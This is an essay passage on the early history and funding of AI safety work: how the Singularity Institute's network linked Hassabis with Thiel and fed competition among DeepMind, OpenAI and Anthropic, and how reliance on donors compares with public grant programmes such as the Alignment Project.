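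Accounts differ on where Hassabis and Thiel met. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, says they met at Yudkowsky's annual conference (the Singularity Summit), which Thiel helped to fund. Metz and colleagues describe a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Hassabis, once one of the world's best young chess players, planned to win him over by talking about chess. Both may be true if the party was connected with the Summit. Either way, Hassabis got his introduction from the head of research at a charity that warned against careless AI development.

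When Google bought DeepMind, Musk lost any influence over it. He had also quarrelled with Google's Larry Page about whether machines would destroy humanity, and at the end of 2015 he helped to found OpenAI as a rival. In 2021 Amodei and about 15 others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, because they wanted tighter controls. The founders of each new company thought they would be more careful than the last, but they also added to the competition. If the institute's introduction started this, that introduction may have hastened dangerous AI more than the institute's papers helped to make AI safe.

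The main reply is that other people would have built much the same technology. Hinton's breakthrough came from Toronto and did not depend on Thiel, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu were soon bidding for the people behind it. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach Thiel. Thiel soon lost interest. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, Thiel backed DeepMind partly because doing so was contrarian, and by late 2012 he thought AI had become too expensive and mainstream.

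In 2010 a company like DeepMind depended on an unusual investor, but by the end of 2012 it had several giant companies to choose from. Losing Thiel's money might therefore have delayed DeepMind by about two years, and the field as a whole by less, since other groups were working on the same methods. But DeepMind wasn't entirely replaceable. Its program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. The later effects are even harder to estimate. Without DeepMind, Musk might never have helped to start OpenAI, and nobody can say who would then have released the first popular chatbot, or when.

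Defenders can also argue that it was better for people who worried about AI to build it first. DeepMind's founders made Google agree to keep the technology out of military use and to set up an independent board to oversee it. Facebook had offered more money but refused the conditions. Choosing Google is some evidence that the founders' concern was sincere, but weaker evidence that the conditions protected anyone, because Google still owned the company, and Musk left the board's first meeting, in August 2015, with no control over what it did.

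Musk's lunch with Hassabis made him worry about DeepMind's work, and that worry led him to pay for FLI's grant competition. It later gave him a reason to start a competitor to DeepMind. The $7 million that went to AI safety in 2015 was about 1% of what Google had paid for DeepMind.

Relying on gifts made this kind of accident more likely. The Singularity Institute needed rich people who took thinking machines seriously, and in 2010 many such people were investors who wanted to own such a machine. An academic with a public grant would have had little reason to run a conference where these investors could meet.

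### What still depends on gifts

MIRI is the clearest case where donations did not open the way to ordinary research funding. Its list of largest contributors includes no public body. It once won a grant for its mathematics in an open competition, but it now mainly campaigns for a halt to AI development. Public research programmes pay for studies, and US federal grants can't be spent on lobbying. The organisers of public programmes also tend to assume that AI development will continue. ARIA's stated aim, for example, is to use AI safely in jobs that now need constant human supervision.

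Independent researchers also have trouble getting grants, because public agencies usually pay institutions. DARPA and NSF planned to limit their new programme to universities. FLI's competition was open to any nonprofit but still excluded individuals who weren't affiliated with one. The Singularity Institute could pay a gifted volunteer directly, as it did with Shulman.

Small projects can cost too little for a government to consider funding. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked FHI for $8,700 and FLI for $49,310, which together would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Her group later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers' opinions. The smallest grant in the Alignment Project's first round was about as large as her two grants combined. Applying to a government fund takes much the same effort whether the applicant wants a few thousand pounds or a million.

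Broad research like FHI's is also hard to fit into a public call for proposals. The Alignment Project invites proposals for reducing the risks of misaligned AI, so applicants have to know roughly how their results will be useful. A philosopher who wants two years to find out which future risks matter most doesn't yet know that. Governments sometimes look beyond engineering. The British grants on systemic safety cover AI's effects on society, and ARIA once asked economists, lawyers and political scientists how society should govern the systems its programme might produce. In both cases, though, the researchers had to start with a question the agency had chosen.

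Company money adds a difficulty that the early institutes didn't have, because the companies behind the Alignment Project have an interest in research that makes their products safer to sell. How much this matters depends largely on how far they influence which projects the government chooses. Even if they have no say, a researcher who wants to show that these companies should stop training more powerful models would do better to seek money from a donor who doesn't own shares in them.
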